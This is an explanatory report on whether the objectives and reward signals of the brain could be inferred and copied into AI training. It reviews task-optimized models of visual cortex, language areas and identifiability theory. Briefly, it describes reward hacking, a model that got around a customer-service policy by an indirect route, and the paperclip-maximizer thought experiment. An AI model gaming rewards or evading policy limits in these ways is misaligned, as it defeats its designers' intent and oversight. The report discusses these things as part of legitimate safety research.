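# Inferring the Brain's Loss Functions and Reward Signals as Alignment Targets

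## Objectives, rewards and the proposal to copy them from the brain

Inferring the brain's loss functions and reward signals is a line of research in AI alignment, the field that tries to make artificial intelligence pursue what people want it to. Its proponents want to work out which quantities the cortex improves as it learns and which experiences the genome makes rewarding from birth. They would then build some of these into the training of AI systems, in place of or alongside the objectives that engineers choose today. The idea draws on neuroscience and machine learning, especially reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from scores. It is mostly a proposal so far, and current methods for inferring objectives from brain data do not yet narrow the candidates to one.

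### The parts of a learning system

An artificial neural network is a large set of simple units joined by adjustable connections, whose strengths (the weights) determine what the network does. In 2019 a group of neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers suggested describing brains by the three things an engineer specifies when designing such a network. The objective, or loss function, is the quantity that learning tends to decrease (a loss) or increase. The architecture is the layout of units and connections. The learning rule is the procedure that changes connection strengths in response to experience. Training data are a natural fourth part, and *Beyond the reducing valve*, a paper on modelling altered states of consciousness, lists all four as dimensions that researchers can vary separately.

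Take a network that learns to tell cats from dogs. For each photograph it outputs a probability *p* for the correct label, and a common loss is −log *p*. A confident right answer (*p* = 0.99) costs about 0.01, a coin toss costs 0.69, and a confident mistake (*p* = 0.01) costs 4.6. The usual learning rule, gradient descent, works out for each weight which direction would lower the average loss and moves the weight a little that way:

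$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here *L* is the average loss and η sets the size of the step. With photographs of tumours and healthy tissue instead of cats, the same objective and rule would produce a very different network, which is why the data belong on the list.

The case for copying only the brain's objective is that architectures and learning rules depend heavily on the hardware. A learning rule that works well in living synapses may work poorly on silicon. An objective specifies what to improve without specifying the hardware, so it should transfer more easily.

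### Rewards and the values they teach

In reinforcement learning the learner acts, and a reward function assigns a score to each situation or action. Since the learner is after a large total over time, it needs to know what a situation will lead to as well as what it pays now. The value function is its prediction of that total:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots \right]$$

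The *r* terms are the rewards that follow situation *s*, in order, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Consider a child and an ice-cream van. Eating something sweet when hungry is a primary reward, one that the genome builds in. The van's jingle is just noise to a newborn. Suppose that eating the ice cream scores 10, that γ is 0.9, and that every visit has the same steps: jingle, queue, ice cream. On the first afternoon the child predicts nothing, so the ice cream comes as a complete surprise. The size of that surprise is the reward prediction error, the reward plus the discounted value of the new situation, minus the value she had predicted for the old one:

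$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

On that first afternoon the error equals 10. If she corrects her predictions by half of each error, standing in the queue becomes worth 5 to her. On the second afternoon, the step from jingle to queue produces an error of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 before she has eaten anything, and the jingle acquires a value of 2.25. After enough afternoons, the value of the queue settles at 10 and that of the jingle at 9, and the ice cream no longer surprises her. The jingle has become a secondary reward, which is something that becomes rewarding through learning, and the usual example for adults is money.

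Her reward function stayed the same throughout. With the same reward function in a place without ice-cream vans, she would have learned to run towards something else. If the van stopped selling ice cream, the jingle would lose its value to her, but she would still like sugar. The things people ordinarily call someone's values, such as honesty or loyalty to a football club, are mostly learned. Copying the brain's reward function into a machine would therefore not copy anybody's values. The machine would have to learn its own from whatever experience its designers gave it.

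### The 2016 hypothesis

Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) gave an early, detailed version of the idea that evolution specifies objectives and leaves much of the rest to learning, in *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*. They hypothesized that the brain optimizes cost functions (their term for both losses and reward-like signals), that these functions differ between brain areas and change as the animal develops, and that the optimization takes place inside specialized structures that exist before learning starts.

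The first of these risks being trivially true, because almost any process can be described as minimizing something. Physicists describe even the motion of a thrown ball this way. Marblestone and colleagues recognized this risk and made a stronger claim. They argued that the brain has machinery for credit assignment, meaning that it can work out which connections, many layers back, contributed to a good or bad result, and that it also has machinery that determines which cost function each of its networks learns from. Even so, an objective need not exist anywhere as a circuit. Under certain forms of Hebbian plasticity, in which a connection changes according to the correlation between the activity of the two neurons it joins, a network ends up minimizing the error in reconstructing its input, although no neuron computes that error. A researcher looking for the cortex's objective might therefore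 be looking for a physical signal or only for the best mathematical summary of how synapses change, and the two require different evidence.

Evolution may need many objectives because a young animal receives very few explicit lessons and an enormous amount of raw sensation. A general-purpose learner could find patterns in that sensation, but it would have no particular reason to find the ones the animal needs, in the order it needs them. Some of the things that matter most leave only a weak statistical trace. The genome also can't specify everything an adult knows. It may be far easier, biologically, to specify a rough cost function that lets the animal learn a solution quickly than to specify the solution itself.

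Their main worked example is a 2012 computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman of how an infant might come to recognize hands. A crude detector uses simple local calculations of visual motion to flag things that make other things move. These are often hands, so a second, more capable learner uses the flags as labels to learn what hands look like. The model then assumes that faces tend to point towards hands, and so learns to judge where people are looking. Genes could plausibly specify a starting detector this simple. The frog's retina, for example, contains a circuit that acts something like a bug detector.

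This is weak evidence about infants. The method works in a computer model, but in 2016 psychologists were still trying to find out whether children use it. Animal behaviour gives stronger support to the broader idea that learning follows an inborn schedule. Indigo buntings memorize the pattern of the night sky while still in the nest, long before they navigate by it, and ducklings store a template of their parent that guides later learning. These cases make an inborn schedule hard to deny, but they don't show what quantity a patch of cortex is minimizing.

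Marblestone has since argued in the magazine Asterisk that AI researchers have substantially mastered architectures and learning rules, while the signals that drive learning remain underexplored. Evolution could not reward only survival and reproduction, he writes, because those rewards would come too late for an animal to learn from them. It built many intermediate rewards, for warmth and food but also for play, exploration and social contact. Squirrels' learning machinery has much the same structure as ours, yet they learn to bury nuts and we learn social deception, and he attributes the difference to the rewards. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher whose work Marblestone builds on, similarly distinguishes the parts of the brain that learn from scratch from the largely innate parts that steer them.

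### The 2024 roadmap and its three routes

Marblestone also co-wrote, with thirteen others, a technical roadmap released in 2024 by the Amaranth Foundation, a philanthropic funder of neuroscience and longevity research. It assesses seven ways in which neuroscience might make AI safer. One is inferring the brain's loss functions, for which the roadmap sets out three routes.

One way to infer the brain's objectives is to use task-optimized networks. Researchers train artificial networks with different objectives on a task that brains also perform, such as recognizing objects. They then check which network's internal activity best matches recordings from a brain area. That network's objective becomes a candidate for what the area learned to do, and engineers could train an AI on it.

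Another approach uses the brain's reward system. The firing of many dopamine neurons closely tracks the reward prediction error, δ, from the ice-cream example. If their firing encodes δ, and a researcher can estimate the animal's values, rearranging the equation gives the reward: *r* = δ + *V*(*s*) − γ*V*(*s′*). The roadmap also covers inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour, and mapping the circuits that send input to the dopamine neurons.

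The last route is to catalogue evolutionarily old drives that many species share. Researchers could give these drives to artificial agents directly, or simulate agents that have them and watch what happens. The roadmap develops this route least. Apart from a sympathetic summary of Byrnes's work, it mainly recommends comparing brain anatomy across mammals.

These routes would have different benefits, which discussions of "loss functions" tend to blur. Copying the visual cortex's objective would at best make an AI's perception more robust, for example by reducing absurd mistakes on unfamiliar images. It would not help determine what the AI should want. Information about motives has to come from the reward system and the old drives, and most of the safety argument depends on those.

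### Why copied drives might make AI safer

The worry behind the argument is reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designer did not intend. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, quotes a borderline case from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In a customer-service test, the policy barred the model from making a certain change directly, but the model found an indirect way to make it. The benchmark counted this as a failure, while Anthropic called it creative problem solving and reported that the behaviour stopped once the policy spelled out its intent. Whether such a move is ingenuity or cheating depends on what the designer meant, which a score captures only in part.

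Today's leading language models get their objectives in stages. They first learn to predict the next piece of text, then to imitate example answers. In the common recipe described in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), they then learn to earn reward from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer, or from an automatic checker where answers are verifiable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 says that training after the text-prediction stage aimed at behaviour in line with a written constitution, and that paid workers help by selecting the responses they prefer.

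A model can easily game a reward that another model has learned from examples. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, leaves training on this kind of reward until last to limit how long the model can exploit it, and penalizes overlong answers. Patches like the length penalty address exploits that someone has already noticed.

The hope in the roadmap is that rewards modelled on human ones would fail less badly. Its example is the thought experiment of the paperclip maximizer, a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which ends up taking everything apart for raw material, including the people who built it. If the machine had prosocial drives like ours, it would be averse to causing mass suffering. A drive towards safe exploration would make it avoid huge and irreversible changes even if it had misunderstood its instructions. Homeostatic drives weaken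 as the agent satisfies them. When we are thirsty, for example, each glass of water is less rewarding than the last, and eventually drinking becomes unpleasant. With a drive like this, the machine would stop finding more paperclips rewarding, whereas a plain maximizer gains as much reward from the billionth paperclip as from the first.

Of these, caution and satiety are the more interesting because they limit the damage if the designers get the goal wrong, as we should expect them to on a first attempt.

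But the argument is a thought experiment, and human behaviour does not fully support it. Not all of our drives saturate. The roadmap notes that the reward for food never shuts off completely, which some researchers blame for obesity now that rich food is everywhere, and it cites speculation that the brain handles money through the same kind of pathway. Satiable drives don't guarantee modest behaviour either. People can drink only so much water, but they still dam rivers to be sure of having it. Humans also have social instincts and a fear of the unknown, yet they have fought wars and remade most of the planet's surface.

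The roadmap's answer is to screen human rewards, keeping the useful ones and discarding those that produce aggression, power-seeking or sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). It adds that an AI with exactly our drives might compete with us for the same niche, so some differences are desirable. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the drives can be cleanly separated. Human kindness may depend on other human traits, such as needing other people or being too weak to do without them.

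Two questions run through the rest of this report. The first is whether the data can narrow the possible objectives to one, ignoring differences that do not matter. Doubling every reward, for instance, does not change the best way to behave, so nobody needs to determine the scale of the rewards. Other ambiguities do matter. Someone who watches a child run to an ice cream van cannot tell whether she wants the sugar, the cold, her friends' company or a few minutes away from her homework, since any of these would make her run. To learn more, the observer has to watch her when these motives would lead to different behavior, such as on a day when the van has sold out but her friends are still there.

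If researchers did recover the brain's objective, it might still not be a good target for an AI. Marblestone himself warns in Asterisk that even a perfect understanding of how the human brain steers itself might not carry over to steering a superintelligence. Researchers understand the circuits behind hunger fairly well, partly because obesity drugs target them. But the roadmap counts affection, parental care and the other social instincts, which an AI designer would presumably want most, among the rewards that neuroscientists understand poorly.

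## Testing candidate objectives for the cortex against neural recordings

Electrodes in the visual cortex can record how neurons respond now, but no instrument can record the objective that shaped those responses over years of development. Task-optimized networks, the first of the roadmap's routes, offer an indirect test. If a network trained to name objects predicts the recorded responses better than one trained to colour in black-and-white photographs, that is some evidence that the area learned something closer to object naming. The strength of this evidence depends on the details of the comparison.

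### Choosing pictures and training the candidates

Most of this work concerns the ventral visual stream, the chain of brain areas that supports object recognition in primates. It starts with V1, where neurons respond mainly to edges, and continues through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). A simple classifier can identify the object an animal is looking at from the activity of a population of IT neurons, even if the object has moved or turned. In a typical experiment, a macaque views pictures on a screen for a tenth of a second each, and researchers use electrodes to count the spikes that follow.

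The choice of pictures limits what the comparison can show. If every photograph of a boat had water in it, a network that detected water and a network that detected boats would predict the neurons about equally well. In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) guarded against this by using 5,760 rendered images of animals, boats, chairs and other objects on randomly chosen backgrounds, at many sizes, positions and angles.

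Ideally the candidate networks differ only in their objective, because architecture also affects how well a network predicts neurons. Nearly all of them are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image and then summarize the results over larger and larger regions, much as the ventral stream does. Such a network predicts neurons to some degree even with random weights, so a careful study includes an untrained copy as a baseline. Cadena, Willeke and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks*, included this baseline when comparing networks trained on different visual tasks, such as detecting edges or solving jigsaws. In most of the trained networks, V4 matched a later layer than V1 did, consistent with V4's later position in the ventral stream, but in the untrained copy both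 areas matched the same layer.

### Fitting network units to neurons

No unit in the network corresponds to any particular neuron, so researchers need some way of comparing the two sets of activity. The most common is linear regression. For each neuron *n*, they look for weights that turn the activity of the network's units into a prediction of the neuron's firing rate when the animal sees picture *x*:

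$$\hat{y}_n(x) = b_n + \sum_j w_{nj}\, f_j(x)$$

Here *f_j*(*x*) is the activity of unit *j*. The network stays frozen, and only the weights *w* and the constant *b* are fitted to the neuron.

A layer can have thousands of units, while the experiment has a few hundred pictures. A regression with that many weights can reproduce every recorded response and still fail to predict responses to a new picture. Researchers therefore restrict the weights and test on pictures left out of the fit. In *Modeling Visual Cortex by Maximizing Layer-wise Multiscale Manifold Capacity*, Yerxa, Chung and Simoncelli (2026) used V1 and V2 responses to 450 pictures. They reduced each layer's activity to 25 combinations of units, used these to fit the neurons' responses to 405 pictures, and predicted the responses to the other 45, repeating this until every picture had been in the test set once. They scored each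 neuron by the correlation between its predicted and recorded responses and reported the layer with the highest median score.

Their regression method comes from Brain-Score, a public benchmark that began in 2018. Brain-Score tests every model in the same way on the same recordings, and it also compares the models' mistakes in identifying objects with those of people and monkeys. This lets researchers compare results from different laboratories, which is rarely possible otherwise. The benchmark's visual scores barely rose in its first six years.

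Representational similarity analysis compares a network with neural recordings without fitting one to the other. For every pair of pictures, researchers measure how differently the population of neurons responds to the two, then do the same for the network's units. This gives two tables of dissimilarities, and the score is the correlation between them.

The two methods can disagree sharply. Suppose that one of a network's 1,000 units signals whether a picture shows an animal, the other 999 respond to colour, and the recorded neurons respond only to animals. Regression would put all its weight on the one useful unit and return a near-perfect match, even though almost all of the network's activity reflects colour. Similarity analysis would return a poor match, because a red bird and a red car produce nearly the same pattern in the network and very different patterns in the brain. But similarity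 analysis does not compare individual neurons. Two populations can have the same table of dissimilarities even if no neuron in one behaves like any neuron in the other, for instance if each neuron in the second mixes the signals of several neurons in the first.

### Correcting for noise

A neuron may fire twelve spikes in response to a picture and nine when the same picture is shown again. No model could predict that difference from the picture alone, so researchers estimate how well a perfect model would do and compare each candidate model with that estimate.

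The estimate starts from reliability, the share of the variance in the recorded responses that would recur if the experiment were run again. To measure it, researchers split the repeated presentations of each picture into two halves, average the responses in each half and correlate the averages across pictures. If the halves correlate at *h*, the average over all the presentations has a reliability of 2*h*/(1 + *h*). For example, a correlation of 0.47 gives a reliability of 0.64.

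Suppose a neuron's recorded responses have a reliability of 0.64, meaning that 64% of their variance is repeatable. A perfect model would predict the repeatable part exactly and none of the noise, so its correlation with the recordings would be √0.64 = 0.8, which is the ceiling for this neuron. If a network's predictions correlate with the recordings at 0.5, dividing by the ceiling gives a corrected correlation of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. Squaring that gives 0.39, so the network accounts for about 39% of the explainable variance, or 25 of the 64 percentage points.

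Readers can easily mistake a corrected correlation for the fraction of explainable variance, which is its square. In *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data*, a network that had learned to classify objects reached a corrected correlation of 0.88 with sites in IT, which corresponds to about 77% of the explainable variance. The correction also depends on an accurate estimate of reliability. If the researchers in the worked example had mistakenly put reliability at 0.5, the same raw correlation of 0.5 would have been corrected to 0.71. With noisy enough data, a corrected correlation can even exceed 1.

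Networks tested on the same neurons have the same ceilings, so the correction affects the best network's score much more than it affects which network is best.

### Object recognition and the inferior temporal cortex

In 2014 the field had decent models of V1 and very poor ones of IT. Yamins and colleagues recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4 in two macaques. They generated nearly 6,000 small networks with one to three layers and random filter weights. The networks varied in 57 settings, such as the number of layers and the size of the region each unit responded to. Networks that were better at sorting objects into eight categories were also better at predicting IT. The correlation was 0.55 among networks with randomly drawn settings and 0.78 among networks with settings tuned for categorization. Networks tuned for categorization, without any neural data, predicted IT as well as networks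 selected for predicting it.

They then built a larger network to recognize objects in a separate set of pictures that shared no categories with the test set. Its top layer explained 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT (a corrected correlation of about 0.70), nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. The layer just below it explained 51.7% in V4, although nobody had built it to resemble V4.

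A hypothetical observer with perfect knowledge of every object's category predicted IT responses less well than the network did, and predicted essentially nothing in V4. So the neurons must encode more than category, and the network's architecture seems to help it capture some of that additional information.

Yamins and colleagues concluded that optimization for recognition performance, by evolution or development, had directly shaped these areas. But they varied the architecture and kept the objective the same, so the study could not show that recognition explains these areas better than other objectives. A network that is good at recognizing objects may simply have good general-purpose visual features, which other objectives might also produce.

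### Learning without labels

One problem with object naming as the brain's objective is that infants receive far fewer labels than the networks do. ImageNet, the usual training set, contains 1.2 million labelled photographs. Self-supervised objectives need no labels because they take the target from the input itself. For example, a network might be given a grey version of a photograph and trained to predict the original colours. Contrastive objectives, the most successful family, train the network to give similar responses to two views of the same picture and different responses to different pictures.

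Early comparisons favored learning with labels over learning without them. *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* (Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte, 2014) used similarity analysis to compare 37 models with human brain scans and monkey recordings, and reached the conclusion in its title. However, many of the models were hand-designed features or older theories of vision that differed from the one deep network in nearly every respect, so the comparison could not separate the effect of lacking labels from the effect of lacking depth.

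In *Self-supervised Neural Network Models of Higher Visual Cortex Development*, Zhuang, Yan and colleagues (2019) compared self-supervised networks with an 18-layer network trained on ImageNet labels and an untrained copy of it. Objectives that drew their target from a single image, such as colouring it, estimating depth or working out how two patches fit together, produced networks that predicted V4 well but IT poorly. Objectives that spread many images apart from one another produced networks that predicted both areas well. The best of these objectives pulls an image towards its near neighbours and away from everything else, and the network trained on it slightly outperformed the one trained on labels.

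The full study, *Unsupervised neural network models of the ventral visual stream* (2021), extended the result. Contrastive networks predicted neural responses in several areas of the ventral stream as well as or better than the best supervised networks, and they still developed brain-like responses when trained only on video from cameras on children's heads. Zhuang and colleagues called this a strong candidate for a biologically plausible theory of how primates learn to see. *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation* (Konkle and Alvarez, 2022) found that a self-supervised model trained to tell individual images apart matched responses in the human ventral stream as well as models trained on categories did.

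I don't think the recordings alone established that labels play no part. In the 2019 experiments, the self-supervised network predicted neurons slightly better than the supervised one, but its mistakes in categorizing objects were less like those of humans and monkeys. Adding labels for 3% of ImageNet, about 36,000 pictures, closed much of that gap. The two objectives were hard to tell apart using neural recordings from V4 and IT but easier using behaviour, which suggests that a test of the cortex's objective should include both. The history also shows that an objective can fail a comparison because engineers have not yet worked out how to train networks on it.

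### Mice and language

Results from one species may not hold in another. In *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system*, Nayebi, Kong and colleagues (2023) found that a network's accuracy on ImageNet correlated at 0.92 with its ability to predict primate neurons. For mouse visual cortex, the correlation was −0.16, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Contrastive networks predicted the mouse neurons substantially better than supervised ones and transferred better to other tasks, such as navigating a maze for reward. They concluded that the mouse has a shallow, low-resolution, general-purpose visual system, while the primate's is deeper and more specialized.

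Training on lower-resolution images, closer to what a mouse can see, also improved the match to neural recordings for several architectures. Testing each objective only with sharp images would have underestimated all of them, possibly by different amounts.

A rival objective, predicting what will be seen next from what has just been seen, has also done well in mice. The model trained on it in *Hierarchical recurrent temporal prediction* matched mouse visual cortex more closely than the other models in that study, and the paper takes this as evidence that the visual cortex as a whole learns to predict its immediate future input. Neither result rules out the other objective, since a comparison can only find the best of the candidates tested.

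A similar difficulty arises with language areas. Networks trained to predict the next word are good at predicting brain activity in people listening to speech. Researchers concluded that this good fit does not support prediction as the brain's objective, because next-word prediction is one of many ways to discover useful features of language. They studied podcast listeners who spoke only English. A network trained to translate German into English predicted the listeners' brain responses just as well as one trained to predict the next word, though their brains had presumably not learned to translate German.

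### A separate objective for each stage

All of these vision networks except the random ones are normally trained with a single objective at the top, and the error travels back through every layer to adjust the weights. Most neuroscientists doubt that the brain can do this. Yerxa and colleagues instead gave each stage of a network its own objective and let no error signal pass between stages. Their network follows the design of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, and has three stages to match V1, V2 and V4.

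The objective derives from a quantity called manifold capacity. If someone shifts or dims a photograph slightly, the activity it produces in a network changes slightly too, and all the patterns that one photograph can produce in this way form its manifold. Capacity is the number of manifolds that a population of neurons can hold while a simple linear readout can still separate them. Capacity itself is hard to optimize, so Yerxa and colleagues used a simplified version. They turned each ImageNet photograph into an eight-frame clip that glides from one random crop to another. They scaled the network's response to each frame to length 1, averaged the responses over the clip, and collected the averages for a batch of clips as the columns of a matrix *C*. The loss is

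$$L = -\lVert C \rVert_*$$

where the nuclear norm, written with a star, is the sum of the matrix's singular values and measures roughly how far the columns spread over independent directions.

With two clips of two frames each, the nuclear norm reaches its maximum of 2 when the response stays the same throughout each clip and the responses to the two clips are perpendicular. It falls to 1.41 if both clips produce the same response. It also falls to 1.41 if the average responses to the two clips are still perpendicular but the response rotates by 90 degrees between the frames of each clip, because the average of two perpendicular unit vectors has a length of 0.71. To lower its loss, a stage therefore has to respond steadily within a clip and differently between clips.

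All three stages use this same loss and differ only in how much they average over. The first stage averages over two frames, the second over four and the third over all eight, and the image region they average over doubles in width at each stage. Later stages therefore have to stay steady through larger changes. An earlier layer-by-layer method had to feed each stage different images to get a comparable effect, which a brain with one stream of visual input could not do.

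Yerxa and colleagues tested the network on 102 neurons in V1, 103 in V2 and 211 in V4. It predicted all three areas better than an AlexNet trained on labels. They also compared it with an AlexNet trained on deliberately misleading images, which makes networks more robust and had produced one of the best models of V2 on Brain-Score. They write in their introduction that their network beats this one, but in their results that the two perform similarly, which is the safer description. In V1, a fixed set of hand-designed edge filters from the 1990s did substantially better than every trained network, whatever its objective.

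They then checked how much of each fit came from the regression. When the regression could use only a few units per neuron, the trained networks fit the recordings clearly better than the random one. In V1, the random network narrowed its gap to the supervised one only when the regression could use hundreds of units. Scores from unrestricted regression therefore understate the contribution of training, which a comparison of objectives needs to measure.

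The behavioural tests gave a stronger result. The researchers froze the first two stages, trained a classifier on top of them, and tested it on distorted images such as blurred, noisy or restyled photographs. It classified 48.5% correctly, against 43.4% for the supervised AlexNet and 39.5% for an otherwise identical network whose first two stages were left random. Its errors were also slightly more like humans' errors. On ordinary photographs, it did substantially worse than the supervised AlexNet.

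The comparison held the source photographs and, nearly, the architecture fixed, but it didn't isolate the effect of manifold capacity. The new network trained on moving clips and the supervised ones on stills, and none of the baselines applied a different self-supervised objective at each stage. When Yerxa and colleagues let error signals pass between stages, or kept only the final objective, predictions got modestly worse in all three areas. This is decent evidence that local objectives don't make a network less like the brain, and weaker evidence that the brain uses them. Yerxa and colleagues suggest that biological constraints like these may help shape real visual systems, but they acknowledge that the nuclear norm has no obvious counterpart in models of neural circuits.

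## Why different objectives can fit the same recordings

Networks trained with labels, contrastive learning or a separate objective for each stage all predict activity in the primate visual cortex fairly well, and the gaps between them are often small. It is hard to infer the objective from a good fit because different objectives can produce similar activity, and recordings that fit one will then fit the others. A poor fit doesn't prove an objective wrong either, since the same objective can produce different activity. Both are problems of identifiability, which is whether data can narrow the possible objectives to one.

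### Two networks that solve the same task differently

The second problem shows up even in a tiny network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, whose objective is to reproduce its input. Each layer only multiplies by a matrix, so a stimulus *x* produces hidden activity *W*₁*x* and output *W*₂*W*₁*x*. There are two stimuli, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Network A passes everything straight through, so both of its matrices are the identity. Network B mixes the inputs and then unmixes them:

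$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = W_1^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both networks reproduce the two stimuli exactly, so each has a loss of zero. In network A, the hidden responses to the stimuli are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have a cosine similarity of 0. In network B, they are (1, 1) and (0, 1), which have a similarity of 1/√2, or about 0.71. Someone who could record only the hidden units would think A represents the stimuli as unrelated and B represents them as fairly similar.

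The methods for comparing networks with neurons give different results for this pair. Regression matches the two networks perfectly because the hidden activity of each is a linear function of the other's. Similarity analysis shows a mismatch because it ignores rotations of the activity but not the linear transformation that relates these two networks.

In a two-layer linear network, multiplying the first layer by an invertible matrix *Q* and the second by its inverse leaves the output unchanged. Starting from this fact, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derived every set of weights that minimizes such a network's error. With enough hidden units, the hidden activity can take almost any form. In one demonstration, the network places items correctly in a hierarchy while its hidden responses, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant. The researchers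 also rearranged the hidden activity of a nonlinear network that recognizes handwritten digits into a picture of two elephants, without changing its answer on any training image.

### When an objective does fix the activity

Ordinary training does not produce similarity tables that look like elephants, so something must narrow the choice of network. One candidate is a preference for small weights. The squared weights sum to 4 in network A and 6 in network B. The minimum for any network that reproduces these two stimuli is 4, and every network that reaches it has a similarity of 0 between its hidden responses. Braun and colleagues proved this more generally for two-layer linear networks. All solutions with the smallest weights have the same table of similarities between stimuli, and the training data determine that table.

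They also found a reason why a brain might settle on such a solution. If synapses fluctuate at random, the expected error grows with the sum of the squared sizes of the hidden activity and the second layer's weights. For these stimuli, that sum is again 4 for network A and 6 for B, so a brain with unreliable synapses would do better with A. Noise in the stimuli or a need to perform well on new data doesn't give A this advantage.

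Even then, the individual units are not fixed. If we rotate the hidden activity of network A by 45 degrees, the responses become (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Their similarity is still 0 and the squared weights still add up to 4, but now both units respond to both stimuli. Real neurons couldn't respond this way, because a firing rate can't be negative. In this example, the only rotations and reflections that keep every response at zero or above are those that leave the two units unchanged or swap them.

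Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026), in *Convex Efficient Coding*, turned this observation into a general condition. They assume that neurons carry the information a task needs while minimizing a penalty on activity and synaptic weights and keeping firing rates nonnegative. Each stimulus can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are the neurons' firing rates. If the region these points span is wide enough to enclose at least one ellipse from a certain family, every optimal solution contains the same neurons, up to reordering. Roughly, the neurons' tuning has to differ enough that any rotation mixing their responses would make some firing rate negative. Most of their proofs require more neurons than stimuli, and checking such a condition is often computationally intractable.

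*Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) gives a related result for larger networks. For a broad class of models, retraining on the same objective with unlimited data and perfect optimization produces nearly the same middle layer each time, apart from a rotation, reflection or shift. The remaining difference depends on how much the later layers stretch or squash distances.

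These theorems show what activity an objective produces, but neuroscientists need to infer the objective from the activity. Two objectives can have the same unique solution. Consider a penalty on the weights of both layers and a penalty on hidden activity plus the second layer's weights, which loosely correspond to the resources needed to maintain synapses and to fire. With the two equally strong stimuli above, both penalties favour the same hidden activity, so no recording of it could distinguish them. If the second stimulus is twice as strong as the first during training, the hidden response to it is twice as large under the weight penalty but only 1.41 times as large under the activity penalty. So recordings can distinguish candidate objectives only if the animal's experience includes situations in which those objectives would lead to different activity.

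### Near-ties in visual cortex

In practice, ties are common. Brain-Score's visual results plateaued for six years on all nine datasets plotted in the roadmap. The roadmap suggests that the models might be too alike, or that the scores might be too noisy or fail to discriminate between models.

The second explanation has good support. Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024) made controlled comparisons among 224 models in *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*. According to their preprint, *Large scale benchmarking of diverse artificial vision models*, models trained only to tell images apart and models trained to match images with text predicted human brain scans almost equally well when other factors were the same. The models' internal activity clearly differed, however, so Conwell and colleagues suggested that the standard ways of linking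 models to brains "may be too flexible". Networks A and B show how that could happen under regression.

Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, found support for the first explanation. They compared hundreds of thousands of dimensions of activity from networks with different designs, tasks and training data. The dimensions that most networks shared also best matched human brain scans. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of its most widely shared dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the brain. This suggests that most of the match comes from the part of the network that depends least on its objective, which would make the match a poor guide to what that objective is. However, each measurement in a brain scan pools the activity of a very large number of neurons, so the scans may have averaged out finer differences between objectives.

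The choice between tied objectives can matter even to an engineer who only wants better perception. The hope was for an AI that copes with unfamiliar images, and objectives that give similar results on ordinary photographs may well differ on unfamiliar ones.

Recordings can sometimes distinguish between training objectives. *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain* compared networks tuned to treat animal-like objects as animals with networks tuned to treat them as objects. In the front part of the human ventral temporal cortex, which earlier work had found to favour the animal reading, the first kind correlated with brain activity at 0.18, the second at 0.11, and a standard ImageNet network at 0.08. These differences were statistically reliable even with only 16 participants, but the first kind's advantage disappeared in the back part of the same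 region. All of these correlations are low, and the networks differed in which categories they learned, a much narrower difference than the one between learning with and without labels. Still, a well-chosen set of pictures separated training targets that a general set might not have.

### Predicting words

Language gives the clearest case of an inference about the brain's objective that failed to hold up. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* (Antonello and Huth, 2024), the podcast study, casts doubt on next-word prediction as that objective. Antonello and Huth scanned five people while each listened to about five hours of stories, and extracted 97 sets of features from language models, translation models and simpler tools such as part-of-speech taggers. Feature sets that were better at next-word prediction also tended to fit the brain recordings better, with a correlation of 0.85.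 Some researchers had taken this pattern as a sign that the brain has the same objective.

Antonello and Huth then measured how easily each set of features could be converted into the others, as an index of how general its information was. This index also correlated strongly with fit to the brain, as did the ease of converting a set into the features of an English-to-German translation model. The roadmap overstates this result by describing it as a tie between a prediction network and a translation network, because the next-word predictors GPT-2 Small and Medium scored highest on every measure. Antonello and Huth showed that the correlation with brain fit supports several explanations about equally well.

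Their other argument is that a network's last layers are best at predicting the next word, yet they explained less of the brain activity than its middle layers did in nearly every part of the cortex tested. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the objective shapes the middle layers too, so a brain trained on prediction could resemble them.

There is more direct evidence for prediction. In *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain* (2023), Caucheteux, Gramfort and King analysed brain scans of 304 people listening to short stories and found that adding information about upcoming words to a language model improved its fit to the scans. They argued that the brain predicts speech over several timescales at once. But words in a story depend on one another. The words "better late than" make "never" easy to guess, so features of "never" will help to predict a brain's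 response to the earlier words even if that brain predicts nothing. In *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?* (2026), Antonello discusses a study by Schönmann and colleagues that supports this explanation. The brain may still learn by prediction, but their findings mean that this kind of evidence can't establish it.

### Grid cells

Some of the strongest claims about objectives concern grid cells, neurons in the entorhinal cortex that fire when an animal crosses any point of a triangular lattice covering the floor. Several groups trained networks on path integration, the tracking of position from one's own movements, and found units with similar lattices. This seemed to show that path integration was the objective that gave rise to grid cells.

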